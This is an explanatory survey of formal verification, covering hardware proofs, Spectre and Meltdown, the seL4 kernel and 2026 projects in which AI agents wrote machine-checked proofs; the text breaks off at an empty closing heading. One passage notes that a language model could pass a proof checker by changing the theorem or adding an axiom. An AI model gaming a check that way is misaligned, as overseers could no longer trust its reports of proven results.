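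The Pentium divided numbers much as people do long division on paper. At each step it chose a digit of the answer, subtracted that digit times the divisor, and shifted the remainder. It worked in base 4, but used the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A negative digit can correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large. In base 10, for example, a 3 in the tens place followed by a −1 in the ones place represents 29. The processor therefore needed only a rough estimate of each digit, which it looked up in a 2,048-cell table using the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor.

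The method depends on the invariant that the remainder p divided by the divisor d lies between −8/3 and 8/3. The correct digit brings the ratio to between −2/3 and 2/3, and the shift multiplies it by 4, which returns it to the original range. Five cells in the table that should have contained 2 contained 0. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, works through the case d = 9/8 and p = 3, which lies at the edge of one of these cells. The processor should subtract 2 × 9/8, leaving 3/4, and shift to get 3 again. With a 0 in the cell, it subtracts nothing and shifts 3 to 12. The register can only hold numbers from −8 up to 8, so the processor treats 12 as −4. The table also has a 0 for −4, and another shift gives −16, which the processor treats as 0, so the entire remainder is lost.

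*Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip under a microscope, traces the fault to a mistake in the mathematical definition of the table, which left 16 entries empty, 11 of them harmlessly. Intel had instead blamed a script that left out five entries.

Intel had found the bug in its own tests in May 1994 and considered it trivial. About one in nine billion random divisions went wrong, and the company estimated that an average user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. Pratt showed that the error rate depends heavily on the numbers being divided. When he started from 1 and applied random arithmetic operations, an error appeared every few minutes. When he divided small whole numbers that he had each reduced by a millionth, one division in 400 had a relative error of at least a millionth. In December IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, and Intel offered everyone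 a replacement, which cost the company $475 million.

According to Pratt, engineers try to write tests that exercise every part of a design, but they write none for table cells they believe the processor can never reach. In a proof, they would have to show that a cell is unreachable before ignoring it. Pratt is equally wary of proofs checked by hand, which he thinks give people unjustified confidence.

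### Proofs that replaced tests

Arithmetic was a natural place to start because a specification already existed. The IEEE 754 standard of 1985 requires the result of a basic operation to be the exact mathematical result, correctly rounded. AMD used the proof assistant ACL2 to prove that the division routine of its K5 processor returns the correctly rounded quotient for any extended-precision dividend and nonzero divisor, in any rounding mode. Russinoff did the same for the K5's square root routine in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*, and AMD changed the routine as a result.

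These two proofs covered short programs stored inside the chip, while later ones covered the circuit design itself. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider* presents a proof for an AMD divider that uses the same kind of method as the Pentium's. The proof covers both the method and the register-transfer description, whereas earlier published proofs covered only the method. Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* explains that AMD wrote a program to translate the Verilog into ACL2 because copying the design into logic by hand could introduce errors.

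Intel at first used proofs in addition to ordinary testing. The proofs looked like poor value because the tests found most of the bugs. For the Core i7, Intel relied more on proof to check the execution cluster, the part of the processor that performs the computations. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009) that the team kept some early simulation but entirely dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list all the interesting situations they can think of and feed in random inputs until each has occurred.

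The cluster implements over 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks up its instructions. The team proved that each one produces the result the specification gives for the same inputs, provided certain assumptions about the surrounding signals are true. They proved the assumptions about the inside of the cluster using an invariant with around 800 parts. They checked the assumptions about the rest of the chip automatically during simulations of the whole processor, and found that many needed refining. The project took about twenty person-years, and the team was about as large as a testing team would have been.

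Three bugs still reached the first chips:

- One store operation signalled an event wrongly for negative infinity. The specification had treated that signal as irrelevant.
- When two programs running on the same core changed a mode setting at the same moment, one of the two values was lost. The team had not yet verified that part of the design.
- Some loads raised the wrong kind of fault. The cluster followed its protocol with the memory system correctly, but the protocol was wrong.

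Tests of the whole chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five to incorrect specifications, two to unfinished work, and none to a faulty proof. This cluster had fewer bugs in the first chips than any other cluster of the processor.

### Language models in hardware verification

According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026), checking a design takes an estimated 60 to 70 percent of a chip's development cost and schedule. Much of this work is writing, which language models can now do. Engineers use them to turn prose specifications into assertions (precise statements such as "every request gets an answer within three ticks"), generate tests, and find and repair bugs. Simulators and solvers then check the models' output.

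Zheng and colleagues warn that an assertion can pass these checks without capturing what the designers wanted. For instance, an assertion about what happens after a request is true of any design where no request ever occurs. People wrote the wrong specifications in the Core i7 project, and a language model can produce such mistakes much faster.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed a group of AI agents that produced a verified compiler and a small chip with a RISC-V processor in five weeks. He submitted the chip for manufacture in August. Hickey reviewed only the statements that the agents proved. He did not read the proofs or write any of the circuit description. The proof assistant Lean checked the mathematics, and solvers compared the circuit descriptions with one another because there is no general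 tool for importing Verilog into Lean.

The proofs cover only part of the chip. Of the 902 one-bit memory elements in the submitted design, 288 came from descriptions that Lean had checked. Those 288 are all in arithmetic units and the circuits that pass data to and from those units. The agents wrote the rest directly in Verilog.

### Capabilities in hardware

Page tables protect whole pages, so they do not stop a program from accessing data past the end of one of its own arrays. CHERI, a research project, extends existing architectures with capabilities that can cover a region as small as a single array. In the CHERI-MIPS version, a capability is a 128-bit value that contains an address, the bounds of the region it covers and a set of permissions. A hidden tag marks each place in memory that holds a valid capability, and writing ordinary data there clears the tag. Programs can therefore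 make a capability only from another that permits at least as much.

This has to be true of every instruction, including those that only do arithmetic. For example, one CHERI-MIPS instruction changes the address inside a capability. It raises an exception if the capability is sealed, meaning that no program may alter it. If the new address is too far away for the compressed format to represent, the instruction returns a plain number without a tag.

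Arm built a prototype processor called Morello with these features. According to the documentation of the *sail* package, software translated Arm's complete internal definition into a Sail model, which became the basis for security proofs. Thomas Bauereiss and colleagues published the main proof in 2022. They proved that while any piece of code runs, the set of capabilities it can reach never grows until control passes to another part of the system, for example through a trap. The model has about 62,000 lines, which became 210,000 in the proof assistant Isabelle. To keep the proof manageable, they derived the theorem from a few conditions on single instructions and then proved that every instruction meets them. The theorem covers only the architecture, so a mistake in Morello's circuits could still break the protection.

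### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that worked on processors whose instructions all gave the right results. Both exploit the way fast processors start on instructions before knowing whether the results will be needed. At a branch, for example, the processor guesses which way the program will go and starts on the instructions there. If the guess was wrong, it discards their results but does not undo their changes to the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data.

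Suppose a service checks that a number i is a valid index into an array, reads entry i, and uses its value to choose which entry of a second table to read. In a Spectre attack, the attacker first sends many valid indices, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then sends an index outside the array that points to a secret byte. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the byte and fetches the corresponding entry of the second table. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the fetched entry remains in the cache. The attacker then times reads from the second table and identifies the byte from the entry that loads fastest.

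In Meltdown, which needs no such service, the attacker's program reads an address that belongs to the operating system. The page table forbids the read and the processor traps, but on the affected chips later instructions have already used the value and left a trace in the cache.

Bar Kama and Kaivola note that a functionally correct processor can still allow all this, since the secret never appears in a result that software can read. An architecture specifies the contents of registers and memory after each instruction, but not how long the instruction takes. A proof that a chip refines its architecture therefore cannot rule out these attacks, and neither can a software proof that uses the architecture as its model of the machine.

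Meltdown also exploits a gap in specifications. The specification of a load usually gives the result when the load succeeds and leaves it undefined when the load faults, so a chip that briefly passes on the forbidden value still conforms. Bar Kama and Kaivola looked for similar gaps in an Intel execution cluster. They required each operation's result to depend only on that operation's inputs, even where the specification leaves the result undefined. Symbolic simulation makes this easy to check, because the name of each value in an output expression identifies its origin.

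In a simplified example of the leaks found, a 16-bit operation leaves its upper eight bits in a part of the circuit that then switches off to save power. An 8-bit operation follows and outputs those leftover bits next to its own result. Of about 2,000 operations, 10.6 percent had at least partly undefined results, and 2.2 percent failed the check. Two months of work uncovered several previously unknown leaks, and Intel dealt with them before the product shipped. The check covers only the data that leaves the cluster, not the time an operation takes or its effect on the cache.

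A more general reply is to add leakage to the specification. In 2021 Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed hardware-software contracts, which state for each instruction what it may reveal, such as the address it reads or the direction of a branch. Let C(p, s) be the list of everything the contract allows program p to reveal when it starts in state s. Let H(p, s) be what an attacker can observe on the real processor, such as changes in the cache. The processor meets the contract if, for every program p and all states s and t,

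C(p, s) = C(p, t) implies H(p, s) = H(p, t).

Like noninterference, this compares two runs. It also divides the work, because programmers have to show only that their secrets never affect C. A contract that lists only the addresses a program reads in its correct run gives them less to check, but a processor open to Spectre violates it. If the contract also lists the addresses the processor reads after wrong guesses, more processors meet it, but programmers must keep their secrets from affecting those addresses too.

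Researchers have proved that some small open processor designs meet such contracts. Zilong Wang and colleagues gave the first of these proofs in 2023, for three RISC-V processors. Commercial processor designs are secret, so outside researchers have to test the finished chips. They run random programs from pairs of starting states for which C is the same and look for differences in the cache. In 2025 Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues used this method on six Intel and AMD processors to test the barriers between programs, operating systems and virtual machines, and found four new leaks.

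## How an operating-system kernel was proved correct

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in supervisor mode. It fills in the page tables, so a single bug in it can undo every protection the processor offers. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does only what its specification allows. The team wrote the kernel, also called seL4, with the proof in mind at NICTA, an Australian research institute.

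Earlier projects had achieved much less. In the late 1970s a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90 percent of the specification but only 20 percent of the proofs. The simplifications they needed also made their kernel about ten times slower. A later project completed its proof, but for an idealised kernel of 320 lines. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The verified version delivers a message from one program to another in 227 processor cycles, close to the 206 taken by a comparable kernel with hand-tuned assembly code.

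### Four descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects several descriptions of the same kernel, each more detailed than the one before. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe four:

1. The abstract specification gives the effect of every system call (a request from a program to the kernel) and every interrupt, but not how the kernel produces it. Where several results would be acceptable, it allows them all.
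2. The executable specification fixes the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote this version as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and software translated it into the proof assistant Isabelle.
3. The C code is the kernel itself. The team wrote it by hand from the prototype, because automatic translation would have made it too slow.
4. The binary is the machine code that the processor runs.

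Each description is a state machine, and each must be a refinement of the one above it. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that links each detailed state s to the abstract states it may represent. For example, R links a chain of records in memory to the abstract list that the chain stores. They then proved the following for every step of the detailed machine:

if R(σ, s) and the detailed machine can go from s to s′, then the abstract machine can go from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′).

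If the two machines also start in related states, induction shows that the abstract machine can match every run of the detailed one. Refinements can be chained, so the proofs for neighbouring layers together show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

The state machines also include steps taken by user programs. In the original proof, such a step may make any change to memory the user can access. The result therefore holds for all user programs, including malicious ones.

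### One system call, from top to bottom

A kernel shares the processor among threads, which are separate sequences of instructions, and runs those with higher priority first. Suppose Alice wants her program to change the priority of a thread T. The program puts the request in the processor's registers and traps into the kernel.

Under the abstract specification, the call returns an error unless Alice's program holds a capability to T. The specification allows any ready thread to run next, or the idle thread, which does nothing. Changing a thread's priority therefore doesn't affect what the specification permits.

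The executable specification is stricter. It has a queue of threads for each priority, and the scheduler searches the queues from the highest priority down until it finds a ready thread. To change T's priority, the kernel has to move T to a different queue.

In C, each queue is a linked list in which each thread's record contains the addresses of its neighbours. The function that changes the priority first checks whether T is in a queue. If it is, the function removes T from the old queue and, if T is ready to run, adds it to the new one. Finally, it writes the new priority into T's record.

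The queues duplicate information in the threads' records, and the two might not match, a possible error that the abstract specification does not cover. The team therefore had to prove, as an invariant, that the queues are well formed and match the records. This guarantees that the thread the C code selects is ready, and so is one that the abstract specification allows.

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. When the team later tried CompCert, the verified compiler, the verified kernel crashed because the scripts that assemble the final program relied on how the previous compiler, GCC, behaved. The team then compared GCC's output with the C code directly. One tool translates the machine code into logic, using a formal model of the Arm instruction set, and automatic solvers check function by function that the result refines the C code. The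 check succeeded at GCC's mild optimisation setting for every function the original proof covered, apart from a few that access the hardware directly. In 2014, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions at the stronger setting that people normally use.

### Designing a kernel for proof

Every operation of the kernel must preserve every invariant, so each new invariant has to be proved for every operation. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, and the kernel's designers tried to keep them few and simple.

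The kernel is small because almost everything else, including device drivers and file systems, runs in user mode. It has only six system calls, five of which require a capability. Most calls first check all their arguments without changing anything and then carry out the request, which can no longer fail. The kernel therefore never has to undo a half-finished operation.

Concurrency is hard to verify because other code may run while an invariant is temporarily false, for example halfway through adding a thread to a list. The verified version of seL4 avoids most of this problem by using a single processor and mostly ignoring interrupts while kernel code is running. A few long operations, such as deleting a large object, poll for waiting interrupts at chosen points. If there is one, the kernel brings its data into a consistent state, handles the interrupt and then restarts the call, including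 its checks. Devices may therefore have to wait, and the team first calculated that the longest possible wait was about a second. They reduced this bound to 481 microseconds by reworking the slow operations, but had not yet verified all of these changes by 2014.

Memory management is the most unusual part of the design. After start-up, the kernel never allocates memory on its own. User programs hold capabilities to free memory, which seL4 calls untyped memory. To create a thread, a program tells the kernel to turn part of its untyped memory into a thread record, and receives a capability to the new thread. Each kernel object therefore occupies memory that a program provided, which later made it possible to state what each program may affect.

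The danger comes when a program wants to reuse that memory. If anything in the system still points to the old thread record, the kernel may later treat unrelated data as a thread. Searching all of memory for such references would take too long. Instead, the kernel keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and only checks whether the untyped capability has any descendants. Three invariants make this check sufficient:

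- If an object contains references to other objects, some capability to it exists.
- Every capability to an object inside an untyped region descends from the capability to that region.
- If object x refers to object y, then y contains information that leads back to x.

Suppose the untyped capability has no descendants. By the second invariant, there are no capabilities to objects in the region, so by the first, those objects refer to nothing. By the third, if anything referred to one of them, that object would have to contain a reference back. None of them does, so nothing refers to them and the memory is safe to reuse. The kernel needs only one quick comparison, but the team had to prove that every operation preserves all three invariants.

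### What the proof cost

The 2009 proof had about 200,000 lines, more than twenty for every line of C. Klein and colleagues give the effort for each part, including the later security and binary proofs:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General methods and tools for the correctness proof | 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
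| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Binary | 2 |

The correctness proof took about twenty person-years. Invariants took up 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement. The team estimated that a similar kernel, including its design, would take eight person-years with the same methods.

Tests and early use had revealed 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but some code checked for 0. Many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The first refinement had already uncovered the deeper mistakes, such as missing checks on user input.

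Changing a verified kernel means repairing its proof, and the number of changed lines does not reliably predict how much work the repair takes. Klein and colleagues added a system call that combined several existing ones, which took a day to write and less than a week to verify. They also added reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message exactly once. This changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, 17 percent of the original proof effort. The kernel creates a reply capability when a message arrives and deletes it after use. Previously, it had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully restricted conditions, on which many invariants depended.

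### Integrity and confidentiality

The abstract specification could itself allow unwanted behavior, as the Bell-LaPadula model allowed System Z, so the team proved further theorems about the specification. Because the code refines the specification, many of these theorems also hold for the code without further proof.

The theorems refer to a policy p, a graph that records what authority each subject has over the others. A subject here is a group of threads together with their memory and other objects. Let fits(p, s) mean that in state s nobody has more authority than p gives them. The policy has to meet three conditions: the running subject cannot control another subject, no subject can grant capabilities to another, and each has full authority over itself. For every kernel step from s to s′, the team proved:

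- **Authority confinement:** fits(p, s) implies fits(p, s′).
- **Integrity:** fits(p, s) implies integrity(p, s, s′), which means that p authorises the running subject to make every change between s and s′.

Suppose p lets Bob's program write to the notice and send messages to Alice's program, which may wake Alice's program if it is waiting for one. Whatever system calls it makes, Bob's program cannot change the plan or obtain the authority to do so. The ban on granting settles whether a right can leak, a question that is undecidable in general, but it also excludes many useful policies. The first condition applies only to the running subject, so designers can give a trusted program more authority and verify it separately.

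Confidentiality, a variant of noninterference, has to compare two runs. The team divided the system into partitions, and the policy determines which partitions may send information to which. Let s ~P t mean that states s and t agree on everything partition P can observe. Let Q be the partition that is running, and let s′ and t′ be the states after one more step. In outline, the theorem is:

if s ~P t, the scheduler's data are the same in s and t, and either the policy forbids Q to send information to P or s ~Q t, then s′ ~P t′.

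What P observes next therefore depends only on P itself, the scheduler and, where the policy permits, Q. By induction, the same is true of runs of any length.

Refinement does not always preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification lets a public variable become either 0 or 1. A program that sets the variable to the opposite of a secret bit refines this specification, because both values are allowed, but anyone who reads the variable learns the secret. The team had to remove from the specification every free choice whose outcome was visible to a partition, and then repair the correctness proof. This took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months they spent on confidentiality.

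The researchers also had to change the kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, the original scheduler leaked information through its decisions. The new one gives each partition turns of fixed length in a fixed order, even if the partition has nothing to do. The theorem also requires that partitions cannot destroy objects they share and that all interrupts except the timer's are switched off. Device drivers must therefore poll their devices.

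### The proofs today

*The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the proofs now total nearly a million lines. Much of the growth comes from supporting new processor architectures, each of which needs its own version of the proofs. The binary proof exists for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V.

Proofcraft, a company that extends and maintains the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August, after the proofs of functional correctness in 2024 and integrity in 2025 (Proofcraft, 2026). In June it finished the functional correctness proof of the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V. That version is for machines such as cars, where one processor may run both vital and unimportant programs and the kernel has to control how much time each gets. Proofcraft is now adapting that functional correctness proof to 64-bit Arm.

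The company also relaxed the fixed schedule that confidentiality requires. Developers used to build a single schedule into the kernel for the life of a system, but they can now load different schedules for different phases, such as one with longer turns during startup. Proofcraft is also extending the proofs to systems with several processor cores, using a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

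### Other routes to a verified kernel

In 2017 Luke Nelson and colleagues at the University of Washington used an automatic solver for nearly all of the proof of a kernel called Hyperkernel. Loops with no fixed limit are difficult for solvers to handle, so the team redesigned the system calls of xv6, a small teaching kernel, so that each takes a bounded number of steps. For example, when a Unix program duplicates a file handle, the kernel has to search for the lowest free number, whereas a Hyperkernel program supplies a number and the kernel checks only whether it is free. The solver verified all 50 system calls and other entry points in about 15 minutes. The resulting interface is unusual and leaves more work to user programs, and Hyperkernel runs on only one processor core.

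In 2016, Ronghui Gu and colleagues at Yale presented CertiKOS, a verified kernel that handles the concurrency seL4 avoids. It has 6,500 lines of C and assembly and runs on several cores at once, with locks that protect individual data structures. They represented the other cores by a log of events, such as taking or releasing a lock. They proved each function correct for every sequence of events that the other cores could add while following the rules for the locks. They could therefore reason about one core at a time and combine the results afterwards, but they still had to write the proofs by hand in a proof assistant.

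Both teams built a kernel to suit their method. *Highly Automated Verification of Security Properties for Unmodified System Software* (Yang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Spoq2, a tool that accepts existing C code unchanged. The user provides a description of the machine's state, the security properties, and an invariant and a termination argument for each loop. The tool turns each function of the system's interface into a step of a state machine, splits it into its possible paths, and uses a solver to check whether each path preserves the properties.

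One example is a function that takes a page of memory from a protected program and returns it to general use. It checks whether the page is already free and, if not, erases the contents and marks the page as accessible. To prove noninterference, Spoq2 compares two runs that differ only in secret contents. The function has two paths, so a pair of runs could combine them in four ways. Because the test at the branch does not depend on secrets, both runs must take the same path, which leaves two combinations to check. If the programmer had forgotten to erase the page, the solver would return two runs in which an outsider sees different contents.

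Yang and colleagues verified four existing systems this way, including Arm's security monitor for confidential computing and a version of the hypervisor (virtual machine monitor) in Linux. They report up to 80 percent less manual work than earlier methods, with fewer than 200 lines of definitions in place of thousands of lines of security proofs. However, the results cover less than seL4's. Spoq2 derives its description of the system's behaviour from the code itself, so a bug that violates none of the listed properties becomes part of that description. Users also have to trust the solver, the program that translates the code, and the analysis that discards paths.

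### What the proofs assume

According to the 2010 version of *seL4*, the proof removes 7,500 lines of C from what an attacker or an analyst needs to consider, and leaves the specification and the assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions:

- **Hardware.** The processor works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it or run it too hot.
- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and control the caches and the processor's stored address translations.
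- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state.
- **The kernel's own view of memory.** The team proved conditions under which the kernel's accesses go to the right places, but people had to judge whether the list of conditions was complete.
- **Direct memory access.** Many devices can write to memory without going through the page tables. A faulty driver could therefore tell a network card to overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, so developers have to verify their drivers.
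- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel but not timing, so it does not rule out attacks like Spectre.

The seL4 project's record suggests that these gaps matter. The project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every unverified area, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version. These results are self-reported, but the comparison is informative because similar programmers wrote both the verified and unverified code.

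Outside researchers found the same pattern in other systems. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. The bugs sat in three other places:

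- Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the connecting code used a network service that can.
- Three were in specifications. One failed to require that the system carry out each request exactly once.
- Two were in verification tools. When the solver crashed, the tool could report that the proof had succeeded.

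Most of these bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, a small part of everything the systems rely on. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built tests for this boundary that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Their study also shows that the length of the list of assumptions is a poor measure of risk, since a few hundred lines of connecting code were enough to invalidate a proof.

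A demonstration for DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 inside a larger system. In 2013 professional attackers working for the agency took over the computers of a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the software of the helicopter's mission computer, which handles the camera and communication with the ground. They began by running the existing Linux software in a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself added no security. They then split that software into parts that could exchange only certain messages, and rewrote the parts for communication and encryption in a safer programming language, while leaving the camera software in Linux.

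In February 2017 the helicopter flew under cyberattack with a safety pilot on board. The attackers had the source code and full control of the camera's virtual machine, and a second attack came from an infected USB stick. They took over some subsystems but could not affect the flight. From the camera's virtual machine, they could at most send false data to the mission-management program.

A single flight is limited evidence, and the argument that the whole design was secure remained informal. The method also works only when security follows from which parts can communicate. The mission program still had to check whether the camera's data made sense, and the kernel's theorems do not cover that check.

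## Proofs written by language models and checked by a small program

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that formal verification would never work for ordinary software. "The discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification," they wrote in a passage Donaldson quotes. Someone might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it then stayed the same. But people keep modifying programs, and the three saw no reason why the new version should be any easier to verify than the old one. The seL4 team later spent a person-year re-verifying their kernel after adding one feature.

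Their paper also objected that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would want to read them. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, argue about it and use the result, so proofs that nobody reads would never earn that trust.

Language models now do much of the work of writing proofs, and a small program checks them. Donaldson, who spent a decade mostly on testing after struggling to make formal methods scale, thinks the models of late 2025 marked a step change. With AI help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. Models have also increased the demand for proofs. Gavran (2026) points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that engineers understand less of a program when an AI agent wrote it, so they need some other reason to believe it works.

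### Trusting the checker instead of the author

Roughly, a formal proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is an axiom or a definition, or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule is that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". Finding such a list may take ingenuity, but checking it only requires comparing each line with the rules. The part of a proof assistant that does this checking is called a kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system kernel.

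Anyone can therefore write the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. A bad model wastes computing time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug. To guard against such bugs, several people have written independent kernels for Lean in different programming languages, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. Lean (2026) invites anyone to add another.

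A model could also pass the check by changing the theorem or adding an axiom that makes it easier to prove. People therefore have to fix the statement in advance and check that the model proved exactly that statement.

One such statement concerns zlib, a widely used compression library. A general-purpose AI converted zlib from C to Lean and proved, in simplified notation, that

decompress(compress(data, level), max) = data

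for all data no larger than max and every compression level. This covers every possible file up to the limit. However, the statement doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller. A pair of programs that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it too.

The theorem also doesn't cover the software that the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack that fed random inputs to a verified version of zlib. It exposed a buffer overflow (an access beyond the end of a reserved area of memory) in the Lean runtime, the code that supports Lean programs as they run.

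### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem tried this approach on a large amount of existing code. Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

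The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzing needs a small test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some part of the library. If anything crashes, the library has a bug. Whoever wrote such a test had in effect already written a specification, namely that no input should cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the project used 239 of these tests, which worked roughly as follows:

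1. A compiler turns the test program and the library into a single file of RISC-V machine code.
2. A model of the machine defines the RISC-V instructions and how Linux responds when the program asks for something, such as more memory.
3. The theorem is that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
4. Claude writes a proof, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks it against the theorem.
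5. If an input can crash the program, the theorem is false and no proof exists. Claude patched bugs of this kind when it found them.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs under 64 MB, so a fuzzer can try almost none of them. A proof covers them all by using invariants. If a loop copies part of the input into a buffer of n bytes, the proof has to show that the position i of the next write is below n on every pass. If some input lets i reach n, this step fails and shows where the bug is.

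The whole project took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports about 180 million lines of proof. One program of 18,000 machine instructions has roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

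The theorems assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed memory budget, and they cover only the parts of the library that the test program uses. Claude failed to prove some of the theorems, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those so that others can try.

The project used RISC-V and a simple C library called musl, but most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder the common combination is to verify. Before a program's own code begins, glibc compares some strings. The string comparison function in musl on RISC-V has 14 instructions and four branches, while the version glibc used on Leip's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

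The security companies Zellic and V12 proved a theorem about every run of an x86 program with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. They used language models guided by experts, beginning in mid-September and publishing the result on October 30. The theorem assumes one particular processor, a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. Under these assumptions, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but the theorem does not rule out a crash during startup.

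All these proofs are about machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler, and one model works for programs in any language. Proofs at this level are much longer, but that matters less when no person has to write them.

Proofs that take little human effort also make more detailed machine models practical. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) use AI agents to verify xv6, the small teaching kernel that Hyperkernel is based on, against the Sail model of RISC-V. Their framework covers address translation, interrupts, direct memory access by devices, and power failures. The seL4 proofs handle several of these only by assumption.

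### Signal's encryption

In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved several secrecy properties of libsignal, the code library behind the encrypted messenger Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of AI agents that produced the proofs. One agent writes the specification in Lean with human guidance. Others search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if it passes the Lean kernel's check against the approved specification.

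The proofs cover four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** outsiders cannot learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication:** each person is really talking to whom they think they are.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the two people have exchanged fresh keys.

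Signal achieves the last two by constantly replacing its keys and deleting the old ones, a mechanism called a ratchet.

These proofs must make assumptions about the underlying cryptography, and Chaudhuri and colleagues use both of the standard approaches. A symbolic proof treats encryption as unbreakable, so the attacker may intercept and alter every message but can decrypt one only with the right key. This approach catches mistakes in how the protocol uses encryption but ignores weaknesses in the encryption itself. In a computational proof, the attacker is any program with limited computing time. The proof shows how to convert a successful attack on the protocol into a method for solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If they are wrong about the problem, the theorem is still true but no longer shows that the protocol is secure.

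The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set. A reviewer can therefore skip more than 99 percent of the text, but the remainder is still three times as long as the C code of seL4.

The verified program is also much smaller than Signal. It is a test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists other omissions: group chats, the phone apps, side channels and key generation. Omitting key generation is a serious gap because, if a phone chose predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages without contradicting any of the theorems.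 The proofs revealed no new flaws in the parts they covered.

These projects answer much of the first objection of 1979. The agents finished the proofs for libsignal and the 123 libraries even though that code, unlike the seL4 kernel, was not designed for verification. The results are only weeks old, so it is not yet clear whether proofs can keep up with years of new releases. At these speeds, though, redoing the proofs from scratch after each release would no longer be absurd.

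### Reading and writing specifications

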